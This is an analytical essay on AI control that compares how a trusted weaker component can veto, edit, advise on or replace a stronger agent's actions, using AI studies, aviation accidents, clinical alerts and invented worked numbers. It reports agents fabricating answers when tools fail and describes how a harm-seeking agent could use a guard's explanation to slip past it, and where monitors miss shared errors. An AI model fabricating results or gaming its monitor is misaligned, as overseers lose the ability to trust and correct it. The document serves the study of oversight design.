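Choosing the words for a patch seems to be a different skill from recognising a harmful text. Under the tightest limit, the 27-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, Google's family of safety models, led to safe texts in 10.9% of cases, compared with 16.5% for the 2-billion-parameter version. Results also depended heavily on the material. With the larger version choosing the words, patches eventually fixed 85.0% of the texts from one collection and 10.1% of those from another. A patch can remove an insult, but if the whole text explains how to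 commit a fraud, removing the harmful parts may leave nothing worth keeping.

A full rewrite can deal with harm that runs through the whole action, but it gives up the main advantage of editing, because every part of the result now depends on the editor's ability, as it does under final authority. The experiment by Verma and colleagues shows this shift. Answers that the original model revised had a similarity of 0.872 to the first version (1 means the same meaning), while those from the separate editor had 0.758 and were less useful. Giving the separate model the suspect answer, instead of asking it to answer the question from scratch, may help it do better but may also lead it to reproduce some of the harm.

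The output doesn't always show whether the trusted component edited an action or replaced it. Ji and colleagues' corrector writes a complete new answer every time, even when most of it is a copy. A program that can change only one marked line gives stronger assurance that the rest is unchanged.

A full rewrite can still improve a stronger model's work if the editor has the right information. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the messages in which eight models reported their work to users. The share of replies that users could not properly use fell from 52% to 36%. For Claude Opus 5 it fell from 72% to 47%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 25% to 13%. The editor could see a record of what each agent had done, so it could explain an unfamiliar name or replace a reference with the thing it referred to. This tested clarity, not safety,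 and the record already contained the facts the editor needed. An editor looking for a subtle mistake in a program would often have to work out the facts itself.

In *Stream Aligner* (2025), a small model corrects each sentence a strong model writes, and the strong model continues from the corrected text. Each correction can influence everything that follows, so the small model doesn't have to rewrite the whole answer. The same approach could suit an agent, with the editor correcting one command and the agent planning the next from the result. The editor would still have to check every step, because the agent may return to its original plan.

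The designer can also have the strong component make the edit. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a guard model explains what is wrong with a proposed action, and the agent either gives up or proposes a revised action, which the guard checks again. The agent has the reasons for each part of its plan, so it is less likely than the guard to break the plan while repairing it. This works well when the agent has made an honest mistake. If the agent is pursuing the harmful result, it can use the explanation to find a version the guard will accept, so safety depends entirely on the second check.

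## Advice: the trusted component flags and another decides

With advice there is no second check, and whoever reads the trusted component's warning decides whether the action goes ahead.

The case for limiting the trusted component to advice is that a weak checker will often be wrong, and a veto makes all of its mistakes binding. When dangerous commands are rare, even an accurate checker like Claude Code's classifier would block mostly harmless ones. A more capable reader of its warnings could let most of those through and still stop the dangerous ones. The reader may also know things the checker doesn't, such as whether the user meant the local branches or the ones on the server. In theory, a warning can't leave a perfectly rational reader worse off, because the reader will ignore it whenever that is best.

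The trusted component can send its warning to the strong component, which can use it to correct an honest mistake. It can also warn a person before the action runs, but that person has to answer in time. Or it can record the warning in a log that somebody reads afterwards. Logging doesn't delay the action, but it helps only if somebody can still undo the harm.

### Warning the strong component

In *Outcome Monitors*, the agents got their warnings from a program much simpler than themselves. The program learns rules from records of successful tasks, such as that a price is always above zero or that a certain field holds one of a few words. It accepts a rule only if every recorded case fits. When a later tool result breaks a rule, the program attaches its note and list of other tools. In one audit, it flagged 79.6% of the planted faults and 1.39% of the correct results.

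Completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1% with the notes. Agents succeeded only with the notes in 62 cases and only without them in 7. After a note, the agents switched to one of the listed tools 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% of the time, repeated the same call 14.0% of the time and made no further call 3.9% of the time. More detail about the fault made no measurable difference, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 percentage points.

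Panthi and Abdelfattah also compared the notes with a second language model that reviewed each tool call before it ran and could send it back up to five times. On 80 further tasks, the notes raised completion by 15.0 points, while the reviewer raised it by 3.75 points, which could be due to chance. The notes added 7% to the cost, and the reviewer added 498%. The reviewer was adapted from a published method, so a better-tuned one might do better. It also examined the tool calls, whereas the faults were in their results.

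The notes raised the completion rate for only one of the two kinds of false data that the researchers planted in a set of 50 retail tasks. When an order had an impossible status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 tasks without the notes and 20 with them. When a payment did not match the price of the items, it completed 35 either way, because the notes led it to complete nine more tasks but fail nine others that it had completed without them. Most of the gain came where the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent, and even a correct warning can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

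False warnings can do the same. On 114 runs without a planted fault, the agents completed 74 with the program and 74 without it, but again the runs they completed were not all the same, as five succeeded only with the program and five only without it. Clear gains appeared only in experiments that used tasks with planted faults. At the unfavourable ends of the confidence intervals, faults would have to affect about a third of all tasks for the notes to do more good than harm. The program also missed more faults when somebody who didn't know its rules designed them from reports of real incidents. It caught about 46% of these overall, with 83% of the wrong values caught but only 22% of the corruptions inside plausible text. The experiments don't establish that such notes make irreversible actions safe.

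Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested a more forceful monitor. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made a chosen tool fail in one of nine ways. They graded 2,100 runs against known answers. Without a monitor, the agents often stated a wrong answer as fact, which the researchers call fabrication. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

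The monitor is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error appears, it reads the record after every step and can send the agent up to five corrections. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. Sonnet then checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. If the answer fails, the agent gets a message explaining the problem and may revise and resubmit once.

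| Outcome | No monitor | Full monitor | Final check by code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Admitted failure or gave no result | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |

An early version asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated and vetoed it if so. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones, because the model was judging facts it could not check. Kaynar and colleagues argue that a mistaken objection now does less damage because the agent can respond to it. That is plausible, but they changed the detector and the response together, so the improvement can't be attributed to advice alone.

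Sonnet 4.6 was stronger than all four agents, so the results don't show what a weaker monitor could do. The two weakest agents gained the most, from 19% to 39% correct and from 33% to 55%, as one would expect if Sonnet's ability was part of the benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The code that compares figures is closer to a weak trusted component. But even the code-only version seems to have kept Sonnet's step-by-step supervision, since the researchers describe it only as switching off the check for the right question.

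Advice also depends on the detector catching the problem. When a tool returned truncated data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It did not act in 224 of those 324 runs, because it was triggered by errors and a truncated file doesn't produce one. A standing instruction never to invent figures, which is advice without a detector, reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not help with truncated data, because the agents had not detected that anything was missing.

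### Warning a person before the action

Hospitals have used this kind of advice for years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software compares it with the patient's other medicines and shows an alert if the combination could be dangerous. The doctor can usually override the alert.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of such systems, cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a year of inpatient records at a hospital in Medina and found that doctors had overridden 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92%). But the rate varies widely. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 medication alerts, also in Saudi Arabia, and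 found that doctors accepted 78% in the emergency room, 74% on the wards and 71% in outpatient clinics. Many of these alerts concerned a dose above the maximum, which a doctor can correct by changing one number.

A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they meant it, the alerts served their purpose in about three out of five overrides. But they may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, and we can't tell which they did from a record of clicks.

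Many overrides are also correct. The same review describes an academic medical center where doctors got an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and introduced more selective rules, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them. Some alerts are badly timed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that tells doctors to verify a patient's home medicines and goes off if they open the form before the pharmacist has finished with it.

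The danger is that overriding becomes a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to dismiss alerts automatically, including the correct ones. The damage this does to advice follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the reader dismisses a fraction *d* of all warnings, true and false alike. The expected loss is then

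*L*(advice) = *d* × *L*(no check) + (1 − *d*) × *L*(veto)

If the reader dismisses true and false warnings at the same rate, the expected loss from advice is an average of the losses from always following the warnings and always ignoring them, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Advice does better than both only if the reader dismisses false warnings more often than true ones, by a large enough margin. An override rate of 90% doesn't show whether the reader does this, because it could come from a careful reader of a bad detector or a careless reader of a good one. In Anthropic's study, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but theirs was an extreme case because they got the same approval request for every command.

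Pilots get far fewer warnings about possible collisions. Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which detects nearby aircraft and can issue an instruction to climb, descend or level off. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airline association IATA, calls these instructions "collision avoidance advice". Procedures normally require pilots to follow them, but on most aircraft they have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

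In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined pilots' responses to 1,176 initial TCAS instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. The data came from twelve months of radar recordings in busy European airspace. Their strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the required speed, and by that standard pilots followed 37.9% of the instructions. A second method allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and a normal rate of acceleration. By that standard, pilots followed 55.0%, and in another 31.4% of cases they moved in the right direction but too weakly. In about 9% of cases they did not respond, and in 1% they did the opposite.

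Alert fatigue is an unlikely explanation because pilots rarely receive these instructions. The recordings contained 1,256 initial instructions in more than nine million flight hours, or roughly one every ten years for a pilot who flies 700 hours a year. Pilots followed level-off instructions much more often than instructions to climb or descend (about 65% compared with 32% by the more generous method). The study did not look into reasons, but surprise may play a part, or a pilot may see the other aircraft and judge the manoeuvre unnecessary.

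In the closest encounters, pilots who followed a TCAS instruction to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 393 feet (five cases). The average was 250 feet when the pilot did not respond (nine cases), and the one pilot who did the opposite passed within 69 feet. With so few cases, these figures only illustrate the risk of not following the instruction.

Here too, the compliance rate depends heavily on how it is measured. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an instruction's duration on average, but fully in only 68% of runs. Training helped, while changes to the traffic display did not. Having the aircraft respond automatically increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for climbs that cross the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers one function that reduces instructions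 in crowded airspace and another that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow them. Giving pilots fewer instructions and making them easier to follow seems more promising than telling pilots to pay attention.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft designers have long disagreed about how far a computer should be able to overrule a pilot. On Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls, the computers normally enforce certain hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed however hard they pull. The Boeing 777 uses soft limits, meaning that the controls become heavier near a limit but the pilot can still go past it with enough force. A soft limit works like advice that takes some effort to reject.

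One of the most important limits is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. With a hard limit, a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb that the computer considers safe, without having to judge how close the plane is to stalling. Supporters of soft limits reply that designers can't foresee every emergency. A pilot might reasonably accept damage to the aircraft to avoid hitting a mountain. The computer may also be acting on false data, and then the pilot needs a way to overrule it.

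This happened on Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers reacted to a false angle of attack by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw most of the people not wearing seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

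The computers compared the values from the three units. They normally averaged the first two, and if either differed sharply from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The method failed when false spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and Airbus has since redesigned the method. The autopilot had already disconnected, but the computers command the control surfaces even with the autopilot off, as AVweb's *Qantas Dive Traced To Computer Glitch* explains.

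The pilots received false stall and overspeed warnings from the same unit, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*. A pilot in level cruise can see that the two are unlikely to be true together and can check the other instruments before acting, whereas the computers acted without such a pause.

### MCAS and the option to override

The Boeing 737 MAX had a different kind of automatic protection, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with electric switches or turn it off with a pair of cutout switches, so formally it was not a hard limit.

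On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people (ATSB). The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the flight-control software MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and that this sensor was reading 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore kept pushing the nose down even though the aircraft was not stalling.

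Several features made it hard for the crew to overrule MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped an automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer, but Boeing had disabled this cutoff for MCAS. If the pilots countered the movement with the electric switches, MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. Boeing had also raised the largest single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the nose-down limit. The crew's manuals did not describe MCAS.

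The captain kept the aircraft under control by repeatedly countering MCAS, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, while regulations allow 75. The evening before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by using the cutout switches. It took them about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and twelve MCAS activations, to find that solution.

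An override is of little use if the person who holds it doesn't know what it is for. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement caused by a faulty sensor, but nobody had told them about the system that could produce that movement.

Warnings were also part of the problem. The false sensor reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with airspeed and altitude alerts. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped, but that message did not work on this aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's assumptions did not match what crews experienced with several alarms at once. According to the Daily Herald, Dana Schulze, the board's director of aviation safety, said nobody had evaluated this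 combination in the simulator.

In March 2019, a false reading led to a similar struggle on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. KNKT quotes the preliminary investigation, which found that this crew did move the cutout switches but could not then trim the aircraft by hand. The aircraft also crashed. Whoever receives a warning needs enough control left to act on it.

MCAS and the Qantas computers both acted on false data when a warning could have left the decision to the pilots. Boeing's records give some evidence of how pilots respond to such warnings. They list 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker, a stall warning, went off. Boeing attributed most of the cases on 737s to faulty angle-of-attack sensors. Crews turned back on 21 of these flights, diverted on three and continued to their destination on five; the decision on the remaining flight is unknown. One of the five was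 the Lion Air flight the evening before the crash, the only 737 MAX on the list. On the other 29 flights, which had no MCAS, a false stall warning mostly just delayed the passengers.

The TCAS results are evidence against relying on warnings alone. Two aircraft on a collision course may have less than half a minute, and a pilot who hesitates or responds weakly uses up much of that time. A pilot who has passed out, like the F-16 student whom Auto GCAS saved, can't respond at all. So the case for a hard limit is strongest when time is short and the sensors are reliable, while the case for advice is strongest when the data may be wrong and the person has time and another way to check.

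### Warnings that somebody reads later

The Lion Air crew that survived also left a warning. After landing, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a pressure light had come on. He did not tell the engineer about the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of the other faults. He also filed an electronic safety report saying that the trim system was running in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8.30 the next morning, roughly two hours after the aircraft had crashed with the same fault.

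Someone who reads a warning later can help only if the warning arrives before the next harmful action and still contains the detail that matters. A person who checks a list of an AI agent's suspicious commands every evening may be able to restore a deleted branch, but probably can't recover a payment to a fraudster.

Later review can find problems that earlier checks miss. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite a study of one agent system in regular use, in which a person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of the silent failures. A reader who isn't holding up the work has time to compare an answer with its source. The findings can also help improve the detector, as long as it is acceptable for the mistake to happen once.

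### What the reader must be able to do

A designer who chooses advice has to decide what happens when nobody responds to a flag. If the system holds the action until someone responds, an unanswered flag blocks it just as a veto would. If the action goes ahead anyway, the flag is not a check. When a company lets agents work overnight, a timeout setting may determine whether flagged actions run, even though the company believes its staff make the final decision.

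Whoever reads the flag also needs to be better placed than the checker to judge the action. In the branch-deletion case, the user knows which branches the request was about, the classifier can only infer this, and waiting for an answer does no harm. Asking the user is better there than a veto or a rewrite. A warning to the agent can also work well if the mistake is unintentional and the agent has another route, as it did in *Outcome Monitors*. But an agent that is trying to cause the harmful result can ignore the warning and go ahead.

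If the person who receives a flag has no more information, skill or time than the trusted component, advice just moves the failure to that person. Suppose a trusted model flags a suspicious function in a payroll program and sends the flag to an office manager who can't read code. The manager can stop the payroll or approve it, but has little to go on except how often earlier flags were wrong. A veto with a quick way to reach a programmer would be safer, since a payroll can usually wait an hour.

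## The four roles compared with the same numbers

The evidence on the four roles comes from aircraft, chatbots, coding agents and hospitals, so nobody can rank the roles by comparing the measured results directly. An invented example that gives every role the same strong component and the same detector can at least show what the ranking depends on.

Suppose the strong component proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful. The detector flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. The strong component succeeds on 90% of the harmless actions. The trusted component succeeds on 50% of all actions and never does harm. As an editor, it repairs 80% of the harmful actions that the detector flags, and edited work is useful 80% of the time. Under advice, the reader stops half of the flagged actions, whether or not they are harmful. A stopped action produces nothing. The strong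 component proposes the same actions whatever check it faces.

With α for the false-alarm rate and β for the miss rate, the 100 harmful actions (*H*) and 9,900 harmless ones (*G*) divide as follows:

missed harms *M* = β*H* = 10

caught harms *C* = (1 − β)*H* = 90

false alarms *F* = α*G* = 198

The detector leaves 9,702 harmless actions alone. If *s* is the strong component's success rate, all four roles get the same number of useful results from these:

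*B* = *s*(*G* − *F*) = 0.9 × 9,702 ≈ 8,732

The roles differ only in what happens to the 288 flagged actions. Let *t* be the trusted component's success rate (0.5), *r* the share of caught harms that editing repairs (0.8), *e* the share of edited work that is useful (0.8), and *d* the share of flags that the reader dismisses (0.5).

| Design | Useful results | Harms | Useful, 2% false alarms | Useful, 20% false alarms | Number of harms |
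|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong component alone | *sG* | *H* | 8,910 | 8,910 | 100 |
| Trusted component alone | *t*(*G* + *H*) | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Final authority | *B* + *t*(*F* + *C*) | *M* | 8,876 | 8,163 | 10 |
| Veto | *B* | *M* | 8,732 | 7,128 | 10 |
| Editing | *B* + *e*(*F* + *rC*) | *M* + (1 − *r*)*C* | 8,948 | 8,770 | 28 |
| Advice | *B* + *dsF* | *M* + *dC* | 8,821 | 8,019 | 55 |

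At a 2% false alarm rate, editing gives more useful results than the strong component alone, because it turns about 58 harmful actions into useful work and loses only about 20 useful results to false alarms. Final authority gives 144 more useful results than the veto with the same number of harms, but only because the example assumes that the backup is harmless and that nothing follows a block. Advice is exactly halfway between no check and a veto because this reader can't tell true flags from false ones.

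A false-alarm rate of 20% is plausible. In the outside test of Claude Code's automatic check, an early version blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. Each false alarm reduces useful results by 0.9 under a veto, 0.45 under advice, 0.4 under final authority and 0.1 under editing. The extra 1,782 false alarms therefore eliminate about 1,604 useful results under a veto but only 178 under editing.

### Break-even points

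Editing is more useful than replacing the action when

*e* > *t*(*F* + *C*) / (*F* + *rC*) = 0.5 × 288 / 270 ≈ 53%

The threshold is slightly above the trusted component's own 50% because the 18 harms that the editor fails to repair give no useful result. At 20% false alarms, the threshold falls to about 50.4%.

Usefulness alone is a poor basis for comparing the roles. An editor that repaired none of the harms it caught would let all 100 harms through, but it would still get 158 useful results from the false alarms, more than the 144 that final authority gets from all its flags.

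To compare safety and usefulness, the designer has to decide how many useful results to give up to prevent one harm. At 2% false alarms, editing gives 72 more useful results than final authority but also 18 more harms, so it is better only if the designer would give up fewer than four useful results per harm prevented. Final authority is best from four to about 388, and above that the trusted component alone is best. At 20% false alarms, the strong component alone is best below about two useful results per harm prevented, editing is best from there to about 34, and final authority is best from 34 to about 316.

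The best detector setting also depends on the role. If the example's detector had the error rates that Anthropic measured for its two-pass classifier, leaving out the slower review would prevent 10.4 more harms under a veto, but would lose about 69 useful results for each additional harm prevented. The loss would be about 30 under final authority and about 9 under editing, though editing would prevent only 8.3 more harms because some of its repairs fail. A designer can therefore use a more cautious detector when the response to a flag loses fewer useful results for each additional harm prevented.

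A veto does better if the strong component can find another way after a block. If it gets a useful result after a share ρ of all blocks, the veto yields *B* + ρ(*F* + *C*), which beats final authority when ρ is greater than *t*, or 50% here. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate reviewing agent that can refuse requests by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to act outside its sandbox. After a refusal, Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases, so it may be above that threshold. The detector can also miss harmful new proposals, so the extra usefulness may come with a few more harms.

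Advice works much better with a better reader. If the reader lets through 90% of the false alarms and stops 90% of the caught harms, advice gives 8,892 useful results and 19 harms at the lower false-alarm rate. At the higher rate, it gives 8,732 useful results, 569 more than final authority, but also nine more harms.

These comparisons also depend on how common harmful actions are, and 1% is probably high for a coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. If it caught the same share here and all seven refusals were correct, about eight of the 720 requests were harmful, or just under one for every thousand actions. With one harmful action in a thousand, the veto in the invented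 example would lose about 20 useful results for each harm it prevented, instead of 2, and final authority would lose about 8, instead of 0.4.

### False alarms over long tasks

As with the 500-command job under a veto, small false-alarm rates add up over many steps. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* harmless steps is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, a 50-step job has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and the chance passes 50% at step 35. Keeping nine out of ten such jobs free of false alarms would require a rate of about 0.2% per step.

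How much this matters depends on the response. The next table assumes that every harmless step works if nobody interferes and that one failed step ruins the job. The last column uses the example's 1% rate of harmful actions and assumes that the job continues through all 50 steps.

| Design | Harmless 50-step jobs that succeed | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong component alone | 100% | 39% |
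| Veto, no recovery | 36% | 5% |
| Final authority | 61% | 5% |
| Editing | 82% | 13% |
| Advice | 61% | 24% |

The veto's 36% is a worst case. If the agent recovered from nine blocks in ten, about 90% of the jobs would succeed.

In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster, because a job that looks dangerous at one step probably looks dangerous at the next. Fewer jobs have any false alarms than the formula predicts, but the affected jobs have several, and recovering from one doesn't help much if the next attempt triggers another. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of one team's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a refusal. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so fewer than 10% of the sessions may have had a false alarm.

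### Errors that both components share

The example applies the same 90% detection rate to every harmful action. A uniform rate is doubtful when both components are language models, because whatever misled the strong model may also mislead the trusted one. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this problem in software testing. If an agent misreads a specification and writes tests from the same misreading, its program passes. A second agent helps only if it doesn't share the misreading, and separate conversations may not prevent that when both agents run on the same model.

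Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Shared mistakes weaken checking, because a model that grades another's work by its own answers passes every mistake it would have made itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

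Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine models were wrong 51 times. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The number of effective votes among *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ is

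*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

For two judges with the same correlation, the formula gives 1.4. The human annotators also disagreed on some of the sentence pairs, so not every "error" was a clear mistake.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these correlations. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed leaderboard data like Kim and colleagues' and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they also found that OpenAI's models looked unrelated when analysed alone and correlated once other companies' models were added, because a mistake that every model in the analysis makes looks just like a hard question. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that this explained only 7% of the panel's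 shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

This dispute matters less to a designer than how often the trusted component fails on the same actions as the strong one. The harm gets through whether the trusted component fails because the case is hard or because both models learned the same mistake.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 harmful actions come from a misunderstanding that the trusted component shares, and that it catches none of these and 90% of the others. Final authority and the veto now each leave 37 harms, editing about 50 and advice about 69. The roles rank in the same order, but editing leaves only about a third more harms than final authority, whereas before it left nearly three times as many. The trusted component acting alone is no longer harmless, since it would presumably make those 30 mistakes itself.

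The order does change if the shared error is in the replacement. Suppose a separate detector catches all 90 harms as before, but the backup makes the same mistake in 20% of those cases. A backup asked to clean up old branches might also delete the ones on the server. Final authority then gives 8,867 useful results and 28 harms. Editing is better, with 8,948 useful results and the same number of harms. The veto is the safest of the four, with 10 harms.

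Choosing a trusted component from a different model family helps somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem and found that checking worked better when the solver and the checker came from different families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

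Two models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Shared failures beyond chance were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones. Similarity of meaning, which is easier to notice, was almost no help in predicting shared failures when used alone. A designer could use a compression test to choose among candidates, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

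A weak trusted component may share fewer errors with the stronger AI. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. But a weak checker also catches fewer errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. A lightweight outside model did no better than the original. Two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its being different from the original. The study is small, but it suggests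 that 90% detection is optimistic when errors are buried in long documents.

Models can also raise the same false alarms. In *HALLMARK* (2026), two language models checked whether citations were genuine. Both were wrong on 274 of 1,119 entries, mostly by rejecting genuine citations, and both missed 30 fabricated ones. Requiring two models to agree before blocking an action would therefore still leave many false alarms.

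Physical systems can have the same weakness, which is why Bansal and colleagues do not allow a car's safety layer to share an input with the obstacle detector it checks. Suppose a fault in a shared input has disabled the detector. If the fault has a 50% chance of also causing an error in the safety layer, and the detector's failure has a 50% chance of reaching the car's controls, one in four such faults would produce a faulty command, compared with none if the safety layer used separate inputs.

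### Harms of unequal size

The example counts a deleted test file and a deleted customer database as one harm each. Suppose instead that five of the 100 harmful actions each do enough damage to cancel out 100 useful results, and the other 95 each cancel out one. If the detector catches all five serious actions and 85 of the others, final authority leaves damage equal to 10 useful results. Editing fails to repair one in five of the caught actions, including one serious one, so it leaves damage equal to 127. Editing still produces 72 more useful results than final authority, which was enough to put it ahead when every harm canceled out one useful result, but is not enough to make up for 117 in extra damage.

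Which harms the detector misses matters as much as how many it misses. If the ten it missed included all five serious ones, final authority would leave damage worth 505, even though the detection rate would still be 90%. Trębacz and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Their reviewer caught 99.3% of planted instructions to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data. When they added deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, but they judged that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block. A designer should therefore measure detection separately for the worst harms. Hobbs and colleagues also say that developers need studies to determine which miss and false-alarm rates are acceptable for a given system.

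### Harm done by the trusted component

A backup controller can crash the machine, and a weaker language model can delete the wrong file. If a share *w* of the trusted component's replacement actions do harm, final authority causes *M* + *w*(*F* + *C*) harms. This is fewer than the strong component alone causes only when

*w* < *C* / (*F* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the share of flags that are correct. At 2% false alarms it is 90/288, or 31%, so even a fairly clumsy backup makes the system safer. At 20% it is 90/2,070, or 4.3%, because the backup now takes over 2,070 times, nearly always from an action that would have been harmless.

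If stopping is safe, the veto is the safest of the four roles whenever *w* is above zero. At 20% false alarms, a backup that does harm in 1% of its actions would raise the harms under final authority from 10 to about 31. That is slightly above the 28 for editing, which assumes the editor adds no harms of its own. An editor can also make a harmless action harmful, which would raise its total.

### Delay and computing cost

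At a 2% false alarm rate, editing produces 72 more useful results than final authority over 288 flags, or a quarter of a result per flag. If writing and rechecking an edit, rather than letting the backup act, loses more than that in time or computing, final authority becomes more useful. Final authority produces half a result more per flag than a veto without recovery.

Delay matters most when a person reads the flags. At two minutes each, 288 flags would take almost ten hours and 2,070 would take 69 hours. A late answer can be as bad as a refusal, so advice may be no more useful than a veto while still letting through the harms that the reader approves. In the Codex snapshot, asking a person about every action outside the sandbox would have interrupted them 720 times instead of three.

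The detector has to examine far more actions than the backup handles, so it can account for most of the computation. Anthropic reduces this by having the fast filter write a single token, yes or no. The slower review can also reuse nearly all of the computation already done on the input. At Anthropic's rates, about 935 of the 10,000 actions in the invented example would need the slower review.

A more capable detector costs more to run, but Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at recognising risk and at working out what the user wanted. If a better detector raises fewer false alarms, it helps most under a veto, where avoiding one saves nine times as much useful work as under editing.

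## How authority changes what a self-interested proposer does

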